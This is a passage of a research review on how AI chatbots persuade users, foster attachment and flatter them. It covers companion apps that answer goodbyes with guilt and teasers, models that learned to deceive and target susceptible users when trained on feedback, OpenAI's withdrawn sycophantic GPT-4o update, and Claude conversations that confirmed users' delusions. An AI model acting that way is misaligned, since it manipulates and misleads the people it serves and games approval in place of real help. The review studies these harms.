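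This is strong evidence that a chatbot's personality can change how attached people become, even when the underlying model is the same. The researchers did not then try to change anyone's mind, so the study isn't evidence that attachment makes people easier to persuade. Attachment could increase a slanted assistant's total influence by bringing people back more often. To test whether it also makes each conversation more persuasive, researchers could give long-term users and new users the same one-sided case.

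### Memory

An assistant that remembers past conversations could learn which arguments persuade someone, or earn more trust by seeming to know them. Kirk and colleagues tested part of this by randomizing whether the model could see a participant's earlier chats. Memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot even though it kept no record of previous conversations.

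So people can feel that a chatbot understands them even if it has no memory, and a month of short chats may not contain enough information for memory to be useful. Neither result rules out an effect from years of conversations, or from access to someone's emails and documents. Both results also concern how people felt about the chatbot, whereas the persuasion trials in which researchers gave models personal information come closer to measuring influence. The gains in those trials were usually small.

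### Voice and time spent

A voice might make a chatbot seem more like a person, and so more comforting or harder to leave. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Participants were told to use it for at least five minutes a day. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes, neutral-voice users 5.6 and expressive-voice users 6.2, so the design changed how long people used the same model.

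The effects of voice on wellbeing are less clear. Among people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. The largest of these differences was 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The advantages shrank with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than comparable text users. These comparisons are weaker than the random assignment suggests, because participants chose how long to talk and the voice itself led them to talk longer. People with equal use in different groups may therefore have differed from the start. The voice versions also had their own system prompts, so their replies differed from the text version's in wording as well as sound.

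In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused the drop.

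### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app's character replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

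This audit shows that the tactics are common, but it can't separate the effects of the product from those of the model, since the apps differ in both. The researchers' experiments with 3,300 American adults come closer to a direct test because they varied how the chatbot responded to the goodbye in otherwise controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That ratio probably exaggerates the practical effect, because someone who has already said goodbye would normally do very little more. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

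The experiments measured an immediate action, not a change of belief, but they are relevant to persuasion because the chatbot got people to do something they had just decided not to do. The people most exposed to the tactic would be those who already talk to a companion the most. In records from three chatbots, one of which was also among the six apps, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, but the share rose above half in the longest conversations.

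Users may punish a company for manipulating them. In the last experiment, people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the character sounded needy or controlling. Manipulation that relies on curiosity is harder for the market to correct, because a user who stays to hear a secret may not feel manipulated.

### Political slant without instructions to persuade

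The slanted assistant with 300 million users has no instructions to persuade anyone, so the closest evidence on whether it would change people's minds comes from studies of models' default political leanings.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 American voters discuss the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models before the 2024 election. All three models tended to favour Biden, although the system prompt did not ask them to favour either candidate. Average support for Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. Relative to a control group that wrote about politics without a chatbot, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The results support the idea of unintended influence, but the study used only one prompt, so it does not show that product design matters. The researchers also could not tell whether the models' slant or something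 else about the conversations caused the increase.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, separated default behaviour from explicit steering. They first measured the political positions of 43 models, then chose models that leaned conservative or liberal on gun control, immigration, policing or taxes. In the experiment, 1,523 Americans had three-minute conversations with these models about policy proposals. The researchers ran each model with two kinds of system prompt, one to make it argue for its side and one that only instructed it to stay on topic and behave naturally.

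With the model's natural behaviour, people moved 0.2 points away from its position, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Explicit steering, done with a few sentences in the system prompt, added 10.6 points. The average effect across all conversations was 3.5 points, but that figure is misleading on its own because the steered conversations account for it. The difference between natural and steered behaviour is the clearest support for the design claim on a political question.

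The result is also evidence against assuming that a model's political leaning will influence its users' views. But it doesn't rule out the slanted assistant, because that assistant's hypothetical effect was 0.1 points and the margin of error corresponds to roughly 1.5 points in either direction. The two studies may not conflict. Potter and colleagues asked people to divide their support between two candidates on a 100-point scale, which can register a slight change, while Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only whether people supported or opposed a proposal.

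An ordinary conversation may not contain much slant. Aldahoul and colleagues also put political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT to five other models, and had a panel of three further models judge the replies. The panel judged most of them neutral. It classed 30% of the replies from Mistral Large 3, the most one-sided model, as liberal and 6% as conservative. A user who asks a few such questions a year would see very little of the slant.

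### Writing suggestions and hidden aims

A slant may have more influence when people put it into their own words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest arguments for one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The opposing versions of the assistant differed in their instructions, so this is another effect of design. As with the steered political conversations, the slant was deliberate. A slant that a model picked up by accident would probably be weaker.

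In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI assistant for financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as resolving a conflict. One version tried to help the user, a second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics. On financial decisions, 36% of people with the helpful version moved towards harmful options, compared with 62% of those whose assistant had a hidden aim. On emotional decisions, the figures were 13% and 42%.

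The extra tactics made no difference, much as in Google DeepMind's experiments on policy and finance. The assistant's aim did make a difference, and the operator of a product chooses that aim. An assistant that earns its owner a commission on whatever it recommends could have an aim of this kind without anyone intending harm. However, the experiment was small, and a real company would also risk complaints and regulatory action if users discovered what its assistant was doing.

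### How training on approval could favour manipulation

Companies can also create these problems without writing a harmful instruction. They train assistants partly on human approval. People compare replies or click a thumbs-up, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they preferred. People may approve of a correct answer, but they may also approve of a reply that flatters them, hides a doubt or takes advantage of their loneliness. If such replies get slightly more approval on average, training will make them more common even though nobody at the company wants them.

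This can only happen if people prefer the harmful replies, and there is good evidence that they often do. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were more willing to use the model again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 55% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to choose it because they felt it understood them, and were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

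The preference has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot already flattered them, so the studies are compatible if people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people preferred a moderately warm model to both a cold one and a very warm one. Training on approval might therefore stop increasing flattery at some level, although that level could still be higher than is good for people.

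The appeal of a warm chatbot fades over a month, so ratings from first conversations overstate how much people will like it later. A company that collected ratings after several weeks would reward warmth less, but it would have to wait longer for each round of training data.

It is harder to show that training on approval turns these preferences into manipulation. Cheng and colleagues think such training has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they did not train a model to test this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly. This shows that the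 mechanism can work, but companies combine users' ratings with other training that may counteract it.

Across 100 models from 2023 to 2025, Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear increase in sycophancy. Neither finding shows the effect of users' ratings alone, because companies change many things between models. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, which shows that a company can release such a model by mistake and then reverse the decision.

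Before release, a developer can count how often a model endorses bad behaviour, and this requires no human participants. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require such audits. The same approach would work for manipulative replies to users who say goodbye, provided the developer tests the finished product with its real system prompt and repeats the test when the prompt changes. It is much harder to test before release for attachment that takes weeks to develop, or for manipulation aimed at a small minority of users, which an average would hide.

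## Studies of reach and cost

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people talk to a chatbot because researchers pay them to. In ordinary life, a campaign's chatbot competes with everything else on a person's phone, and most people will never open it. Political scientists often follow John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Laboratory experiments measure acceptance, but the exposure and distribution claims are largely about reception, so testing them requires measuring how many people a message reaches and what it costs to reach them.

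### What a campaign pays for a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two survey experiments, with 10,417 participants in total, comparing chatbots with the material campaigns already use.

In the first experiment, researchers tried to persuade people that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Others talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose instructions drew on training materials for door-to-door canvassers. A control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately. Five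 weeks later, each effect had fallen to about 5 points. Whether the chatbot presented itself as an AI or as a human made no detectable difference.

Campaign advertisements are usually much shorter than three minutes, so the second experiment used real ones of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered three issues, including the conservative case against raising the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements tied on the share of people who supported the position, but the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement.

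The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations. A second set of advertisements offered $1 for a conversation and produced 102. For comparison, they worked out what a campaign would pay to recruit people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

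| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues assumed that the 5-point effect from the survey would hold, so that 20 conversations would persuade one person. This assumption favors the chatbot, because they counted a conversation if the person typed even one message, whereas the typical participant in the experiments typed four. Of the 102 conversations that the $1 offer produced, 73 had at least two messages from the person. Counting only those raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

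The advertisements offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and fewer than 1% of them exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that, at that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and having the chatbot talk to all of them would persuade about 5,500. The researchers concluded that chatbots were probably not a greater threat to democracy than existing campaign methods for now, because it is hard to find an audience for them.

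### The assumption behind the $100

Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional campaigning costs $100 per person persuaded, compared with $48 to $74 for the chatbot. The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends almost entirely on one assumption.

Chen and colleagues' example of conventional campaigning is a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip, which costs a campaign about 5 cents per view near an election. In the survey, the teacher's video still had a 5-point effect after five weeks. But participants had to watch it and were told to pay attention, so the effect on YouTube would be smaller. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, which leaves an effect of 0.05 points, or one person persuaded per 2,000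 views. At 5 cents a view, persuading one person costs $100.

They applied no reduction to the chatbot. The table shows the result of applying the same reduction to both.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison compares the advertisement's cost when it keeps 1% of its effect with the chatbot's cost when it keeps 100%. If both keep the same share, the advertisement is 48 to 74 times cheaper, because a view costs 5 cents and a conversation costs several dollars. Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, the advertisement is cheaper than the chatbot with any of the three recruitment methods, as long as the advertisement keeps more than about 2% of its effect.

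Equal reductions may understate the chatbot's effect, because someone who types replies is paying at least some attention, while many people look away during an advertisement. But in the transcripts, people who came through Meta seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than the paid participants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

Their conclusion that advertising is easier to scale also depends on this number. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people. With the 1% assumption, it would persuade 21,000 of them, fewer than the 57,000 from the Meta advertisements. With the median expert's 14%, it would persuade 294,000.

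Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer because experts tend to be overconfident when they predict persuasion, and because real campaigns often achieve very little. The main evidence on campaigns is *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, in which Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns did change minds when they contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect soon afterwards, but the effect faded.

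These findings concern votes, while the $100 and the $48 to $74 are the costs of changing one opinion about a policy. Someone who comes to support lower tuition fees for immigrants may still vote for the same candidate, so changing a vote could cost much more with either method.

Newer models, which outperformed campaign advertisements in the 2026 study by Chen, Kalla and Le, would make a chatbot campaign cheaper, but advertising would still cost less. If a model persuaded twice as many people per conversation, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $24 and $37, still several times the median expert's estimate of $7 for an advertisement. An outsider who has to find an audience would save just as much by halving the cost of recruitment.

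### An assistant that people already use

Almost all of the money in these trials went to getting people to start a conversation. The computing cost about 5 cents per conversation. A company whose assistant people already use doesn't have to recruit anyone, so with the same 5-point effect it would spend about $1 per person persuaded. The extra cost would be even lower, because the company would have paid for the computing anyway to answer the user's question.

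The owner of a popular assistant is thus in nearly the opposite position from a campaign. But the owner would probably still need to instruct the assistant to argue for a side, because models behaving naturally had no detectable effect in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues. Employees, journalists or users might discover such an instruction.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He already used it to plan meals and look for work, so no campaign had to pay for his attention. He told it his views on issues such as immigration and asked it to compare the Senate candidates.

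The assistant had refused when the user raised politics earlier. This time it agreed to compare candidates by his own criteria, but said it shouldn't tell him how to vote. A company can therefore create or end a very large number of political conversations by changing its rule on refusals, even if its number of users stays the same. In the formula linking reach and effect, reach means the number of people who get an answer on the subject, which may be far lower than the number who use the product.

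### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The number of Americans who use chatbots for election information is still fairly small. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October 2026. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them to find information about the midterm elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey, reports that most of these users looked up candidates' positions or checked claims they had seen elsewhere. Two in five of these users, about 3% of all adults or roughly 8 million people, wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

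*From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people in Scotland in the week before the 2026 parliamentary election. Of those surveyed, 71% had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, and 7% had used one to help decide how to vote. Among those aged 16 to 24, 13% had used one to help decide.

Survey estimates of chatbot use depend a good deal on the question asked. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the 2024 British general election. About 13% had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the vote, but when asked where they got political information, only 9% named chatbots, while 54% named television. The difference between the British 13% and the American 8% is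 therefore not evidence that use had fallen.

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, reports no rise in Britain or the United States. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that, in August 2025, 75% of Americans never got news from chatbots.

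Surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, so it helps to check them against actual conversations. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Only 3.9% contained anything political, even though Zu's definition included practical matters such as a complaint to a government agency. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. The collections do not represent all users, partly because one contains only conversations that people chose to share publicly.

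In the Pew survey, 15% of chatbot users asked about the midterms. If the same share of the slanted assistant's users asked about the disputed reform, the slant would have to move them by about 0.7 points to shift the average across all users by 0.1 points. This assumes a more persuasive model, but the larger effect would also be easier to detect. An experiment limited to people who ask about the reform would need about 90,000 participants in each group instead of four million. It would be more than twice the size of the largest experiment on persuasive conversation so far, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run it.

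People who ask chatbots about news also differ from the general population. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those with little interest. People who follow the news closely probably have firmer opinions and hear more competing arguments, which should make them harder to influence. But users also trust news from chatbots far more than non-users do (44% compared with 17%). An experiment that randomly assigns people to a chatbot includes many who would never have consulted one, so the average effect it finds could be too high or too low for people who do.

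Some voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Only a small share of an assistant's conversations will be about such races, but a voter who knows nothing about either candidate for a local office has little basis for doubting a slanted answer. An assistant's total harm might therefore be concentrated in contests that national surveys would miss.

### Chatbots compared with web search

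Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also compared the effects of asking a chatbot about politics with those of searching the web.

In one study, 1,147 British residents were asked to research two of four political topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. About half used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and the rest used a search engine. Everyone rated how far they agreed with a set of true and false statements before and after the research. Afterward, people believed the true statements more and the false ones less, and the improvement was nearly identical in the two groups. People with chatbots also finished slightly sooner.

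The researchers also asked about political opinions. Doing research moved participants somewhat toward progressive positions, again by nearly the same amount whichever tool they used. Because the search group shifted too, this looks more like an effect of reading about the topics than of left-leaning models. A trial of chatbots alone would have suggested that the models were responsible.

This is the best evidence so far that replacing a search engine with an assistant has little effect on average opinion. However, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the slanted assistant would shift opinion by a tenth of a percentage point. The margin of error on the difference in opinions ran from about -0.12 to +0.16 on a seven-point scale. The trial also covered only one country and three families of models, none with a reputation for extreme bias.

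In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and found no difference from the ordinary version. This is surprising, given how large an effect the same instruction had in other experiments, but the trial's design may explain it. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, while the main analysis measured whether people became better informed. If the model pushed some people toward a true statement and others away from it, the effects could have cancelled out in the average. The trial is therefore weak evidence that instructions to persuade are harmless.

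### Experiments on social media platforms

No company has published an experiment on how its assistant affects its users' political views. The closest comparisons are experiments that social media companies have run or allowed on very large audiences.

The largest study took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with a button to report that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 others saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) compared the groups using public voting records. They estimated that the version with pictures produced about 60,000 extra votes directly, or one for every thousand people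 who saw it, and another 280,000 through those people's friends. The version without pictures had no detectable effect on voting.

So an effect of the size imagined for the slanted assistant can be real and add up to a large number. Facebook could detect it only because it had withheld the message from a random holdout group of users. The result also supports the design claim, because the text of the reminder was the same with and without the pictures. But the experiment is a poor guide to persuasion. A reminder prompts people to do something they already approve of, and the extra voters presumably included supporters of both parties. Most of the extra votes also came through friends, whereas conversations with an assistant are private.

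Early results on changes in political attitudes seemed reassuring. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes and their hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. Other studies of Meta's platforms compared what people saw with what they believed and also found no effect.

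Gauthier and colleagues suspected that these studies had tested the wrong change. Participants had been using the algorithm for years, so the studies could show only what happened when it was turned off. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between the two kinds of feed, so the researchers could test turning the algorithm on as well as off without the company's help. They assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

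People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also became 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, and gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise. Their party loyalties did not change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one made no detectable difference to any of these views.

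The likely explanation is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow and whose posts they kept seeing after the algorithm was removed. If so, the 2020 experiments do not show that the algorithms had no influence on attitudes, since some of that influence may have lasted after their removal. An assistant could have a similar lasting effect if people went on using sources it had recommended. A company that tested its assistant by taking it away from long-standing users might then find no effect and wrongly conclude that the assistant had not influenced them.

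The headline numbers make the result on X look firmer than it is. Only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, so the comparison that found an effect involved about 1,200 people. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could be from about 1 to 10 points. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently from other users, in ways the researchers could not measure.

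Even so, a shift of several points in seven weeks is far larger than 0.1 points, and it came from a modest change in content. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. An assistant with a similar slant should not be expected to have the same effect, because exposure to political content is so different. About half the posts on either feed were political, and users saw them without asking for them. In Zu's collections, 96% of conversations with chatbots had no political content.

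### Forecasting reach before release

The distribution claim holds up well for campaigns, propagandists and anyone else who has to find an audience. Reaching people accounts for most of their costs, so a threshold on persuasive ability would do little to stop them unless the model was so persuasive that a small audience was enough. But this is no reason to relax the tests for models used in popular assistants, because the owners of those assistants already have an audience.

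The evidence for the exposure claim is more mixed. Tens of millions of people ask assistants about politics, but most conversations are about something else. Using an assistant instead of a search engine appears to have close to zero effect on opinion on average, though no trial has been precise enough to rule out a small slant or long enough to test months of use. The experiment on X makes a cumulative effect plausible when people see political material every day. People may get much more advice from assistants about health, money or relationships, which election surveys do not measure.

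Developers can also estimate reach before release more easily than the case for monitoring implies. A new model usually replaces an older one in a product whose audience the company already knows, though a developer launching a new kind of product does have to guess how many people will use it and for what. For example, before changing its model in October 2026, a company could have counted the users who had asked about the midterms in the previous week and multiplied that number by the effect it measured in an experiment.

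Such a forecast can quickly go out of date. Zu found that when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, Americans did not bring up politics with chatbots much more often, but they expressed more opinions, used more emotional language, and took more extreme positions. Conversations outside the United States showed no comparable change. A developer that had counted political conversations a month earlier could have predicted roughly how many there would be, but would have had little idea how their content would change.

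## Records from deployed chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot can examine what millions of people ask it in daily life and how it replies. Any monitoring of persuasion after release would depend on these records. Companies have published little of this material, but enough to judge how quickly they notice harm and how much of that harm they can measure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

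During training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made this worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without each change to see which mattered most.

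OpenAI checked the new version in several ways before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

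The company chose to rely on good numbers rather than the vague unease of a few experts, mainly because users had responded well.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

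### Which test would have caught it

A capability threshold would not have stopped this release. The update made the model more agreeable, which is different from making it better at changing people's minds. The four-level persuasion scale that OpenAI had abandoned earlier that month rated a model by its most persuasive content, so a model could stay at the medium level and still encourage a user to resign in anger.

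A test of propensity might well have stopped the release. A developer could reliably detect a rise in sycophancy of about five percentage points between successive versions by using the 2,000 Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used to measure it. OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to that process. It also committed to treating problems with personality, deception and other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions and user trials look good. OpenAI discovered this harm after release, and its main response was to strengthen its pre-release checks.

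Two days of real use revealed what weeks of preparation had missed, which supporters of monitoring can cite as evidence for it. OpenAI itself concluded that real use helps it find subtle problems. But the trial with a small number of users was also real use, and its results were misleading because OpenAI was looking at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. Including more users would have made those results more precise without correcting this problem.

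The problem was also discovered quickly largely because the change was sudden and obvious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails in March, a month before the update. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Restoring the earlier version removed the sudden increase in sycophancy, but that version was the one people had been writing about in March.

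### Harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions searched more systematically for this kind of harm in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or acts against those values. This definition includes some cases that aren't persuasion, such as people asking a chatbot to decide for them, and excludes some that are, such as people changing their minds for good reasons.

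A conversation rarely reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A more capable Claude model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe.

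The table gives the rates for severe cases. Two of the rates come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study. The last column counts conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

| Type | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
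| Reality distortion | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of harm from action distortion were slightly more common than severe potential because the researchers looked for them in moderate cases as well.

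The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, so the overall average understates the risk for people who ask about their private lives.

Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality through sycophancy, and rarely through outright invention. Typically, a user sought confirmation of a suspicion, Claude gave it, and the user added a more elaborate one. In some conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and chance events as proof that people were stalking the user. Researchers found a similar pattern in short experiments on flattery, but in these conversations the belief could grow over dozens of exchanges.

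Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. They assume that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, which they may not. The estimate is also for conversations, so it doesn't show how many people are affected. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have about a 14% chance of at least one. If most came from a small group who return to the same delusion every day, nearly everyone else would have almost no risk. The researchers could not tell these possibilities apart because they examined each conversation separately.

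The ratings are also approximate. They came within one level of a human reviewer's rating in more than 95% of test cases, but there are only four levels. A reviewer's "severe" and the model's "moderate" would count as agreement. If ratings were spread evenly, random guesses would meet this standard about 60% of the time. The first filter discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have received the full rating.

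### A rising trend and favourable ratings

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects cannot fully explain the increase.

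The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and a new model alone should have caused a more abrupt change. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. The share could even have risen because newer models make fewer simple errors. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of disempowering conversations stays the same.

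For all three types, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Users also gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, but much lower ones when they had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed contrary to their values. Someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to resent it, unlike someone who regrets sending a message.

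A company that relied on these ratings to detect reality distortion would therefore miss much of it, and a company that trained on them might increase it. To test the second possibility, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, then had a preference model choose among several replies to each. Developers train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use it to score a chatbot's replies during training. Anthropic's preference model neither substantially increased nor reduced the share of disempowering replies. This suggests that a company can keep some of the bias in users' ratings out of its training, but that ordinary training on preferences does not make disempowering replies less common.

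A similar study would have trouble finding the slanted assistant. Biased information counts as moderate reality distortion, but a description that is slightly warmer toward one side looks acceptable when a model rates each answer separately. The researchers would have to compare many answers to the same political question to find the slant.

### How many people show reliance or distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users, rather than conversations, show signs of three problems in a given week.

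| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

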